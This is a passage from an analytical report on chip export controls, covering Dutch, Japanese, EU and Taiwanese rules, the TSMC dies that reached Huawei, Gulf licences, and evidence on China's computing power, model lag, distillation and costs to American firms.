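| NXT:1970i and 1980i | Overlay error above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | September 2024 | Netherlands only |

The Dutch list also covers equipment that finds defects on finished patterns, software for designing DUV masks, and any equipment designed to make a restricted DUV machine process at least 1% more wafers an hour. China already owns many of these machines, so without the last control, a factory that can't buy another one could get some of the same benefit by upgrading those it has.

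### Japan's list of 23

Japan announced its controls in March 2023, three weeks after the Dutch government told parliament of its plans, and they took effect that July. They cover 23 types of equipment: eleven for depositing materials on a wafer, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heating and one for inspection. The first Dutch order had six equipment entries. Japan's list is longer mainly because Japan has companies in nearly every stage of chipmaking, whereas the Netherlands is dominant in lithography and strong in a few kinds of deposition.

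The Japanese rules don't name China either, but they exclude it from the simplified general licence that exporters can use for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. A company therefore needs the trade ministry's approval for each sale of a listed machine to China.

Japan and the Netherlands did not copy the American rules in full. The United States restricts what its citizens may do to support advanced chip factories in China, which forced American engineers to leave some of them in 2022. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands adopted an equivalent rule for its own citizens. A Chinese factory could therefore lose its American maintenance staff and still get help from Japanese or Dutch engineers, as long as they did not export restricted parts or technology.

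### What international and European lists leave out

The main international agreement on dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 members. They agree on common control lists, but each government decides which licences to grant, and no member can veto another's exports. China and Taiwan are not members. Changes to the lists require unanimity, so Russia, which is a member, can block them. This makes the arrangement poorly suited to restricting China's access to AI chips, and governments adopted all the controls of 2022 and 2023 outside it.

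The EU's list traditionally followed Wassenaar and similar bodies. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, the November 2025 update was the first to include items on which those bodies had not agreed, placing them in a new "500 series". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) instead describes the additions as commitments that all member states have accepted, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission probably chose this wording because it is legally allowed to update the list only within the framework of internationally agreed controls.

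The new series covers quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips. It has a separate entry for computers that contain such chips, according to AFM, a Spanish association of machine-tool makers. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* reports that Britain is adopting similar controls. A European company reselling a server containing restricted AI chips to a buyer in China may therefore need a European licence as well as an American one.

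An EU listing also protects small countries politically. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* explains that the Commission wants to keep individual member states from facing foreign pressure alone. Beijing would find it harder to punish the whole EU for a licence requirement than to punish the Netherlands. But member states still decide on individual applications, so an American official who wants to block a particular ASML sale has to ask the Dutch government.

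No American ally appears to control model weights as such. The EU list has no entry for them, and even if it did, openly published weights would be exempt because the list's general notes exclude software and technology "in the public domain". European governments can require a licence for an unlisted item if they tell the exporter that it may be used for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. That power could conceivably cover a private weights file, but only case by case and after an official has noticed the transfer. The French developer Mistral, for example, does not need a dual-use licence to send a model abroad merely because the model is powerful.

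### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

Taiwan's role differs because its sensitive product is the chip itself. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips that other companies design. It stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, after BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips for Huawei. Four years later TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, opened a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. A die is the piece of silicon with the circuits on it, which is then packaged with memory and connections to make a finished chip.

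The die matched one that TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency hardware company Bitmain. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List.

CSIS, citing government officials, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had them all. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, put the number at nearly three million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C processor combines two dies of this type, so two million would be enough for up to a million processors, before losses in packaging. Even the lower figure is many times the number of chips in any smuggling case prosecutors have brought, although each die is much less powerful than an H100. These dies also make it harder to estimate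 how many chips China can make itself.

Sophgo, a new customer, sent TSMC a chip design, and TSMC manufactured it. If Sophgo was acting for Huawei, the main deception was about who the customer was. TSMC could have looked more closely at the design, since a large die with many identical calculating units resembles an AI processor however the customer describes it. Reuters reported in April 2025 that a US investigation could cost TSMC $1 billion or more.

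### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS first responded with a letter requiring TSMC, from 11 November 2024, to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made with 7-nanometre or finer processes. In January 2025 it issued a public rule for the whole industry, the foundry due diligence rule. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that a logic chip made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. They need a licence to send the chip to China unless they can overcome the presumption.

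BIS published a list of approved chip designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and created a further category of authorised designers from Taiwan and other partner countries. A statement from one of these designers about a chip's performance can be enough to show that the chip is not restricted.

For other designers, the rule relies on the number of transistors, a physical measure that is hard to fake. The foundry calculates it by multiplying the density of its process by the area of the silicon. With a process that fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a phone chip of 100 square millimetres has about 9 billion, while an AI die of 600 square millimetres has about 54 billion. The presumption no longer applies if the foundry or an approved packaging company outside China confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This limit rises in 2027 and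 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

Like the performance density limit, the packaging condition is meant to stop buyers from combining several small chips. Because the final packaging has to happen elsewhere, a company BIS trusts counts all the silicon in the product. The condition also burdens Chinese companies that design chips for cars or phones, which have to use approved packaging companies even if their chips have nothing to do with AI.

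According to Morrison Foerster, the rule on rented chips that BIS issued in November 2026 also gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption when a designer is neither approved nor authorised, and the remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. This treats a customer's nationality as a warning sign in itself. Checking the transistor count might have stopped Sophgo's order, but it wouldn't reveal that a company was ordering smaller chips on Huawei's behalf. The new rule also keeps the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips in force for every destination.

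In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei, SMIC (China's largest foundry) and several hundred other organisations to its list of restricted buyers. Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to send them controlled high-technology goods. This changed little for TSMC, since American rules already kept it from supplying Huawei. It matters more for the smaller Taiwanese companies that supply chip factories with chemicals, parts and construction work, because they are less attentive to American law and have more to fear from prosecution in Taiwan.

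### Licences for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia make neither advanced chips nor the machines used to produce them, but they have the money and energy for very large data centres. American companies have needed a licence to send advanced chips to either country since 2023, mainly because officials feared that the chips or access to them would pass to China. The US government has used the requirement to bargain over how the two countries use the chips and where they invest.

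President Trump announced an AI partnership with the Emirates during a visit in May 2025. Under a preliminary agreement described by Reuters, the country could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati technology company, and the rest to American companies with data centres there. The Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones to prevent diversion of the chips, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

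The licences came more slowly. In September 2025 Microsoft received permission to send the equivalent of 60,400 A100 chips to its data centres in the UAE. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which it did not publish in detail.

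Each of those two allotments is very large compared with what the other controls allow. Even at the TPP of the slightly older B200, 35,000 chips come to about 1.26 billion TPP (35,000 × 36,000), or 105 times what a data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Compliance with the unpublished conditions therefore matters a great deal. There are some reasons to expect it. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and both recipients want more chips every year, which Washington can refuse. But the recipients also have some influence over Washington, because Nvidia and the American cloud companies would lose business if it refused.

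In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which is meant to turn such deals into a general policy. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government helps selected groups with diplomacy and financing. The order requires these groups to comply with export controls, so a package for Saudi Arabia, for example, would still need BIS's approval for the chips.

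The US AI exports programme aims to get other countries to build on American technology before Chinese companies can offer an alternative. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should treat the programme as economic statecraft, and not use it to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Their criticism only partly fits the Gulf agreements, because Nvidia would have sold chips to both countries without help, but only the government could ask for security conditions and investment in return. The programme seems more useful in poorer countries, where a loan guarantee might decide whether a ministry buys from Microsoft or Huawei.

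### The quarrel over American reach

Allies objected to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have subjected many of them to chip quotas. Morrison Foerster lists their protests among the circumstances in which the Trump administration dropped the rule. The sharpest current dispute is over the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026. It would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' machines.

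Stanciuc reports that the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" because each country should set its own export rules. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). He warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. The company expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, down from nearly a third in 2025. A 20% share of sales equal to last quarter's €11.7 billion would be about €2.3 billion.

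The ban on servicing may hurt China more than the ban on sales. Lithography machines need spare parts, software and adjustment throughout their working lives, so a factory that loses ASML's engineers will gradually get less output from machines it has already paid for. The servicing ban would also affect how every other customer sees ASML, since a buyer in India or Malaysia might wonder whether a later American law could stop maintenance of its machines.

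The bill's Senate sponsors defend it partly on grounds of fairness, saying it would level the playing field for American technology companies. If Applied Materials may not sell a machine to a Chinese factory but a Japanese competitor may sell a similar one, the factory still gets its machine and only the American company loses out. The sponsors can also point out that the 150 days give allies a chance to keep control of their own exports. BIS offered similar terms in December 2024, when it extended its controls on foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, on the understanding that they already had comparable controls or would adopt them.

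ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales will only push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, and Beijing was already funding a domestic industry before the Dutch controls began. Still, Chinese factories that can buy ASML's machines have little reason to use unproven local ones, and a servicing ban would give them a reason to replace even their older ASML equipment with local machines.

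The allies have a better argument, which is that the United States now licenses H200s for China while asking the Netherlands to stop maintaining lithography machines that are several generations old. There is a case for treating the two differently, because a chip becomes obsolete in a few years while a lithography machine can produce chips for decades. But the American government takes 25% of the H200 sales, and a Dutch minister who has to explain ASML's losses to parliament is likely to mention that.

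Neither government wants a complete break. Sjoerdsma lobbied against the bill in Washington in June and, on the same trip, signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). In September Prime Minister Rob Jetten said he was confident of a compromise (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten*). By late November his cabinet was preparing in case Congress passed the restrictions as part of the annual defence bill.

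## What chip controls have done to Chinese AI

Chinese developers may find ways to build good models with fewer chips, so a shortage doesn't necessarily slow Chinese AI. Even if the controls do delay Chinese models, they may cost American companies more than the delay is worth. The effects on China's computing power, its models and American business therefore need separate evidence.

### China's computing power

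Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. An H20 counts as about 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.5. Because the unit leaves out memory and software, it undervalues the H20 for running models and probably overvalues Huawei's chips, which are harder to program.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It covers purchases up to about the end of 2025 and adds up four sources:

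| Source of chips | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |

The figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips come largely from company reports and are the most reliable. The estimates for smuggled and rented chips come from simulations that picked each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, many thousands of times. The results depend heavily on those ranges. When prosecutors brought the Supermicro case, the median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. The estimate for rented chips includes a multiplier to account for data centres that nobody has found yet.

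A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the computing power needed to train and serve China's models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared results only afterwards. Their agreement is encouraging, but the uncertainty is wide enough that it could be partly luck.

Chinese official figures are lower than ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million for chips inside China. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites 788 exaflops of 16-bit capacity in June 2025 and a forecast of 1,037 by the end of that year. An exaflop is a quintillion operations per second, so the forecast equals about 1.05 million H100s at 989 trillion operations per second each. Smuggled chips, which their owners have good reason not to report, account for more than half of the difference.

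*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts Chinese companies' share of the world's leading AI chips at just over 5% by computing power at the end of 2025. It counts only chips that the companies own openly. This is compatible with ChinaTalk's estimate, in which legal imports and Huawei chips come to about 1.16 million, or 6% of a world total of 20 million. The rest of ChinaTalk's estimate consists of smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers.

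Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of total AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Their share was about 14 million H100-equivalents, five times ChinaTalk's estimate for China. The ratio is rough because these companies rent out part of their capacity, including to Chinese customers.

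China's share has fallen over time, which may be due to the controls or to much higher spending by American companies. Sales of the H20 are more direct evidence of the controls' effect. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. If they had all been H100s, China would have gained almost 1.3 million more H100-equivalents. This is an upper limit, because H100s cost more and Nvidia might not have had that many to sell.

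Smuggled and rented chips together come to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so they may have made up for all the computing power that customers lost by getting H20s instead of H100s. Chinese companies would probably have rented some chips abroad anyway. Still, the comparison suggests that the controls before November 2026 changed where China got its computing power more than they reduced how much it could use.

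### Huawei's chips and the memory shortage

Huawei makes most of China's domestic AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 of its Ascend processors in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 4.5 million and 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best processor in 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is about 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch's ranges.

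Other estimates of Huawei's production are similar for 2025 and less clear for 2026. The chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated 507,000 units in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites unnamed people who expected up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for about 800,000 processors at two dies each.

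To make more chips, Huawei needs good dies and fast memory. Its main manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy EUV machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC also has to discard more dies. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so the proportion of dies without one shrinks quickly as dies get larger:

Yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

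Epoch AI illustrates the effect of die size by assuming a 70% yield for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, the yield would be about 18% for a die of 665 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's 2025 processor, and 35% for one of 400, the size in the Ascend 950. Huawei probably chose the smaller die for this reason. Actual yields may differ, partly because manufacturers can sometimes switch off a faulty part of a die and use the rest.

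SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to packaged processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Even so, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity would no longer be the bottleneck by the end of 2025.

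The bottleneck is now high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the processor. Stacking the dies lets the processor get data much faster than it could from ordinary memory. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron make nearly all HBM.

On 2 December 2024, BIS added separately sold HBM to 3A090, the control-list entry for AI chips. The limit is a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack, and BIS noted that every stack then in production exceeded it. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to Korean memory. The control does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, since other parts of 3A090 cover the finished chip.

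Chinese companies anticipated the control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and stockpiled it. Epoch AI estimates that they bought about 13 million stacks in the last few months of 2024, while Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* gives SemiAnalysis' count of 11.4 million from Samsung. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes and Huawei's 2025 processor needs 128 gigabytes, or eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for 1.4 to 1.6 million processors before losses in packaging. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

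Epoch's breakdown of Huawei's production in 2026 shows how much depends on that stockpile:

| Processor | Memory | Units in 2026 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only one processor in six uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half use slower memory, which suits processing a user's question but not generating the answer. Epoch's estimates for smuggled memory are its weakest. It derived them from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

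Epoch's longer forecast assumes that Huawei has only Chinese HBM. In that forecast, Nvidia's output in 2026 is nearly 200 times Huawei's, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Chinese memory makers have expanded, and Nvidia has only 11 times as much HBM. But its newer processors then get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei's, so its output is still about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

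The forecast could be wrong about how quickly Chinese memory makers improve. Huawei also does better in total memory bandwidth, where it is forecast to reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028 instead of 1%, and it links thousands of processors into one system to make up for their individual weakness. Neither comes close to closing the gap. The limit on Huawei's production is the effect of the controls with the strongest evidence, because both causes, a lack of lithography machines and a lack of memory, are easy to trace.

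### How far Chinese models trail

On 3 December 2026, the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public models with private weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates this gap from scores on a general index of AI ability. The best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first private-weight model to reach Kimi's score, and had done so 93 days earlier.

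The lag depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. It will drop again when a better open-weight model appears. Raschka also compares only public models, so a developer that keeps its best model private for months looks less advanced than it is.

Other measures give longer lags. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks alone. The best open-weight model on those tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's general index showed a shorter average lag of four months between January and May 2026. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI (2026)).

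Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. It did equally well on some of CAISI's mathematics tests; on one, both V4 and the leading American model, GPT-5.5, scored 96%. But on a programming test that CAISI had never published, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On abstract puzzles from a private set, the scores were 46% and 79%.

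Developers can train on published tests, deliberately or because the questions are widely available online, and they report the tests on which their models do well. Unpublished tests avoid both problems. The essay *How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the lag by almost half. That correction would raise Raschka's 93 days to about six months, although the essay used different models and tests.

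Chinese models seem to be weak at cybersecurity. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on tests of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The scores come from a joint assessment by the British and American governments' testing institutes, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). A week earlier, *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) had described the same model as possibly ending the American lead, partly because users ranked its text above that of a recent Anthropic flagship. Both reports can be right, because users can prefer a model's text even if the model is poor at cyberattacks.

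A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much two models differ in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete, and calculates that the leading closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the leading open models can. If progress speeds up, a 4.4-month lag will mean a larger difference in ability.

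The estimates put the best Chinese models between three and eight months behind, with the longer figures more credible for difficult practical work. Four years after the first chip rule, none of the series shows public Chinese models falling steadily further behind. Raschka puts the lag at release at 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes a British government analysis that found the lag in cybersecurity had fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7.

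### What Chinese developers say about chips

Chinese developers have complained about chips for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company had never had a problem with money and that its problem was bans on advanced chips. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI devoted large amounts of computing power to research, while his own team used most of its capacity to serve customers. Model rankings don't capture this effect of a chip shortage, because a company can still finish one flagship model but has to give up experiments that might have improved the next.

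The rule on rented chips has made the complaints more specific. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes Reuters reporting, says the release could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says there could be a lag of up to nine months.

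These forecasts come mostly from unnamed people, and a company that is late with a model may prefer to blame Washington. Moonshot's forecast is also conditional, because the rule does not cut off all rentals. But the companies also have a reason to play down shortages, since investors and customers want to hear that the next model is on its way. So their admission that chips are a problem is fairly good evidence of a real shortage.

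### Why the lag is smaller than the shortage of chips

Suppose the computing power behind leading models grows fourfold a year. A country with a fifth of its rival's computing power would then be about 14 months behind, if nothing else differed. A three-month lag would correspond to about 70% of the rival's computing power, and an eight-month lag to about 40%. China's models are closer to the frontier than its chips alone would explain, so other factors must be narrowing the gap.

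A national chip shortage may hardly affect the score of China's best model, partly because training one model takes only a small share of the country's chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its maximum speed would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month, and such a cluster is less than 4% of ChinaTalk's total for China. The shortage does affect how many companies can do such a run, how many experiments they can do beforehand and how many users they can serve.

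Stockpiles have also delayed the controls' effect. Before BIS closed the link-speed loophole in October 2023, Chinese customers bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s, which are still useful. Huawei's stock of TSMC dies and Korean memory supported its production through 2025 and into 2026. Companies also need many months to install chips, train a model on them and release it. Models released in 2026 therefore reflect the chips China could get in 2024 and 2025, and a shortage that begins now would show up mainly in 2027.

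If ChinaTalk is roughly right, renting and smuggling filled much of the remaining gap. Rented chips may matter more than their 36% share suggests, because many are Nvidia's newest and Nvidia can service them in their data centres. Moonshot has China's best model, and according to Faisal it rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. BIS has now restricted the kind of access Moonshot depends on.

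Efficient methods have also helped. The German broadcaster DW says Chinese companies have responded to the chip restrictions with open models built on "good enough" technology. DeepSeek's models use only a small part of their weights for each piece of text, which greatly reduces the calculation needed. CAISI found that V4 was cheaper to run than the comparable American model on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

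But efficiency is a weaker explanation for catching up than it seems, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and an American developer with many times the chips can use them too. A method that doubles what each chip can do helps the company with more chips at least as much. Efficiency can explain a small lag only if Chinese developers are consistently better at it, or if extra computing power brings American developers smaller and smaller gains.

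### Distillation

The explanation American officials favour is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many problems and collects its answers, preferably with the reasoning written out. It discards the answers that fail a check and trains its own model to imitate the rest. Without a stronger model, the developer would need to run its own model on each hard problem many times and train it on the few successes, which takes far more computing power.

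Distillation is therefore a way around chip controls, because American chips do the heavy computation and only text crosses the border. It is also cheap, since even the most careful developer might need only a few billion tokens, the word fragments in which companies measure text. Ten billion output tokens from GPT-5.4 mini would cost $45,000 at the $4.50 per million that CAISI lists, although larger models cost several times more.

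On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). American developers do routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the United States objects to companies distilling somebody else's model against the terms of use.

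Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes. One American official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The pattern of results is consistent with distillation playing a large role. A developer that learns from a rival's model must wait for its release and then needs a few months to collect answers, train and publish. That would produce a short, fairly steady lag however many chips the rival had. Distillation might also explain the longer lag in cybersecurity, because American developers block many requests for help with attacks, which leaves less to copy.

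Neither pattern is proof. Chinese developers could also be a few months behind because they read the same research and hire from the same universities. Developers that use distillation still need a large cluster, because distillation can't replace the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of ordinary text.

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation at about the time BIS restricted rentals. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) blames both for the delay to GLM-5.5, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the two together. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will therefore be difficult to say how much of the change is due to chip controls.

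### The cost to American companies

Nvidia has lost the most. It earned $17.1 billion in China, including Hong Kong, in the year to January 2025, or 13% of its revenue. When the US government restricted exports of its H20 chip to China that April, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in chips and purchase commitments. It said it had also missed $2.5 billion in sales that quarter and expected to miss $8 billion in the next. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, has estimated that the Chinese market for AI chips could be worth $50 billion a year.

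Nvidia could replace some of its lost Chinese sales, however. It has been unable to make enough chips for most of this period, so it could use factory capacity meant for Chinese orders to fill American ones. Chips designed for China, such as the H20, are the exception. Few other customers want them, so the H20 write-off was a real loss. If the worldwide shortage ended, the Chinese market would become more valuable to Nvidia and the controls would cost it more.

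Smaller suppliers may have suffered more, relative to their size. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, followed American companies whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell more than market movements would predict, losing a combined $130 billion in market value. Their profits, bank loans and employment also fell. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers whom the controls didn't cover, and the study found no sign that they replaced those customers with others in the United States or friendly countries.

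The study covers export controls on many kinds of technology, and most of its evidence predates the AI boom. Its share-price data also reflect investors' expectations, which may have been too pessimistic. The study is more useful as evidence that controls hurt ordinary suppliers than as a guide to what restricting AI chips costs, because demand for those chips from other customers has been so strong.

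### Whether the controls helped Chinese chipmakers

Some evidence supports Huang's warning that restrictions could help Huawei. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, and its headline put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. Epoch AI found that Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of new AI computing power in China. Cambricon, a smaller chipmaker that had sold about 170,000 chips in total by ChinaTalk's count, is targeting 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

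The effect extends to suppliers. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, planned a share sale that could be the largest by a chip company in China, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT is set to challenge DRAM*. Chinese companies could previously buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Korea. SemiAnalysis now expects CXMT to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

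The controls' most lasting effect may be on software. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's processors but went back to Nvidia's after failing to complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers there to help. Huawei learns what to fix from each attempt like this, and few Chinese developers would make one if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

China was trying to replace foreign chips before the controls began. Beijing set up a large state investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, and it has continued to push domestic chips since Washington allowed sales of the H200, so some of Chinese chipmakers' growth would have come anyway. Huawei's market share in China rose because its main competitor, Nvidia, had to leave, while Huawei's output remained below 4% of Nvidia's. The controls have given Chinese chipmakers more customers and more money, but have also denied them the machines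 and memory they need to use that money well.

That combination could change in the 2030s. If Chinese companies learn to make good lithography machines and enough HBM, they will also have a protected home market, experienced engineers and software that no longer depends on Nvidia. Epoch AI's most optimistic case gives Huawei 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would be far below Nvidia's output but several times what China has today.

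### What would have happened without the controls

Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing China today with a China that could buy whatever chips it wanted, which can only be estimated roughly. In November 2023, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that China and other restricted destinations had accounted for 20% to 25% of the company's data-centre revenue. If China alone bought a fifth of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, it would get 4.6 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power China has accumulated.

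Chinese companies might not have bought so many chips. If each chip equals 2.5 H100s and costs about $40,000, the order would cost some $74 billion, and Chinese technology companies spend much less than American ones. Alibaba, for example, promised in 2025 to spend about $53 billion over three years on all its cloud and AI infrastructure. Even half the order, though, would nearly double China's computing power in a year.

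A fair comparison has to do more than add chips to today's China, because other things would also have changed without the controls. Nvidia's supply is limited, so many of the chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to American data centres, and American models might have progressed more slowly. Chinese developers would have had less reason to distil American models or to write software for Huawei. Beijing might have limited imports anyway, as it did with the H200, but it might also have been less worried about depending on Nvidia if Washington had never cut off supplies.

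Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon can buy any chip it likes. Computing power alone is not enough to produce a leading model, and a country with skilled researchers can do well with less of it. But Ergo is a poor guide to how Chinese developers would do without controls, because America's strongest developers keep their best weights private, while China's release theirs.

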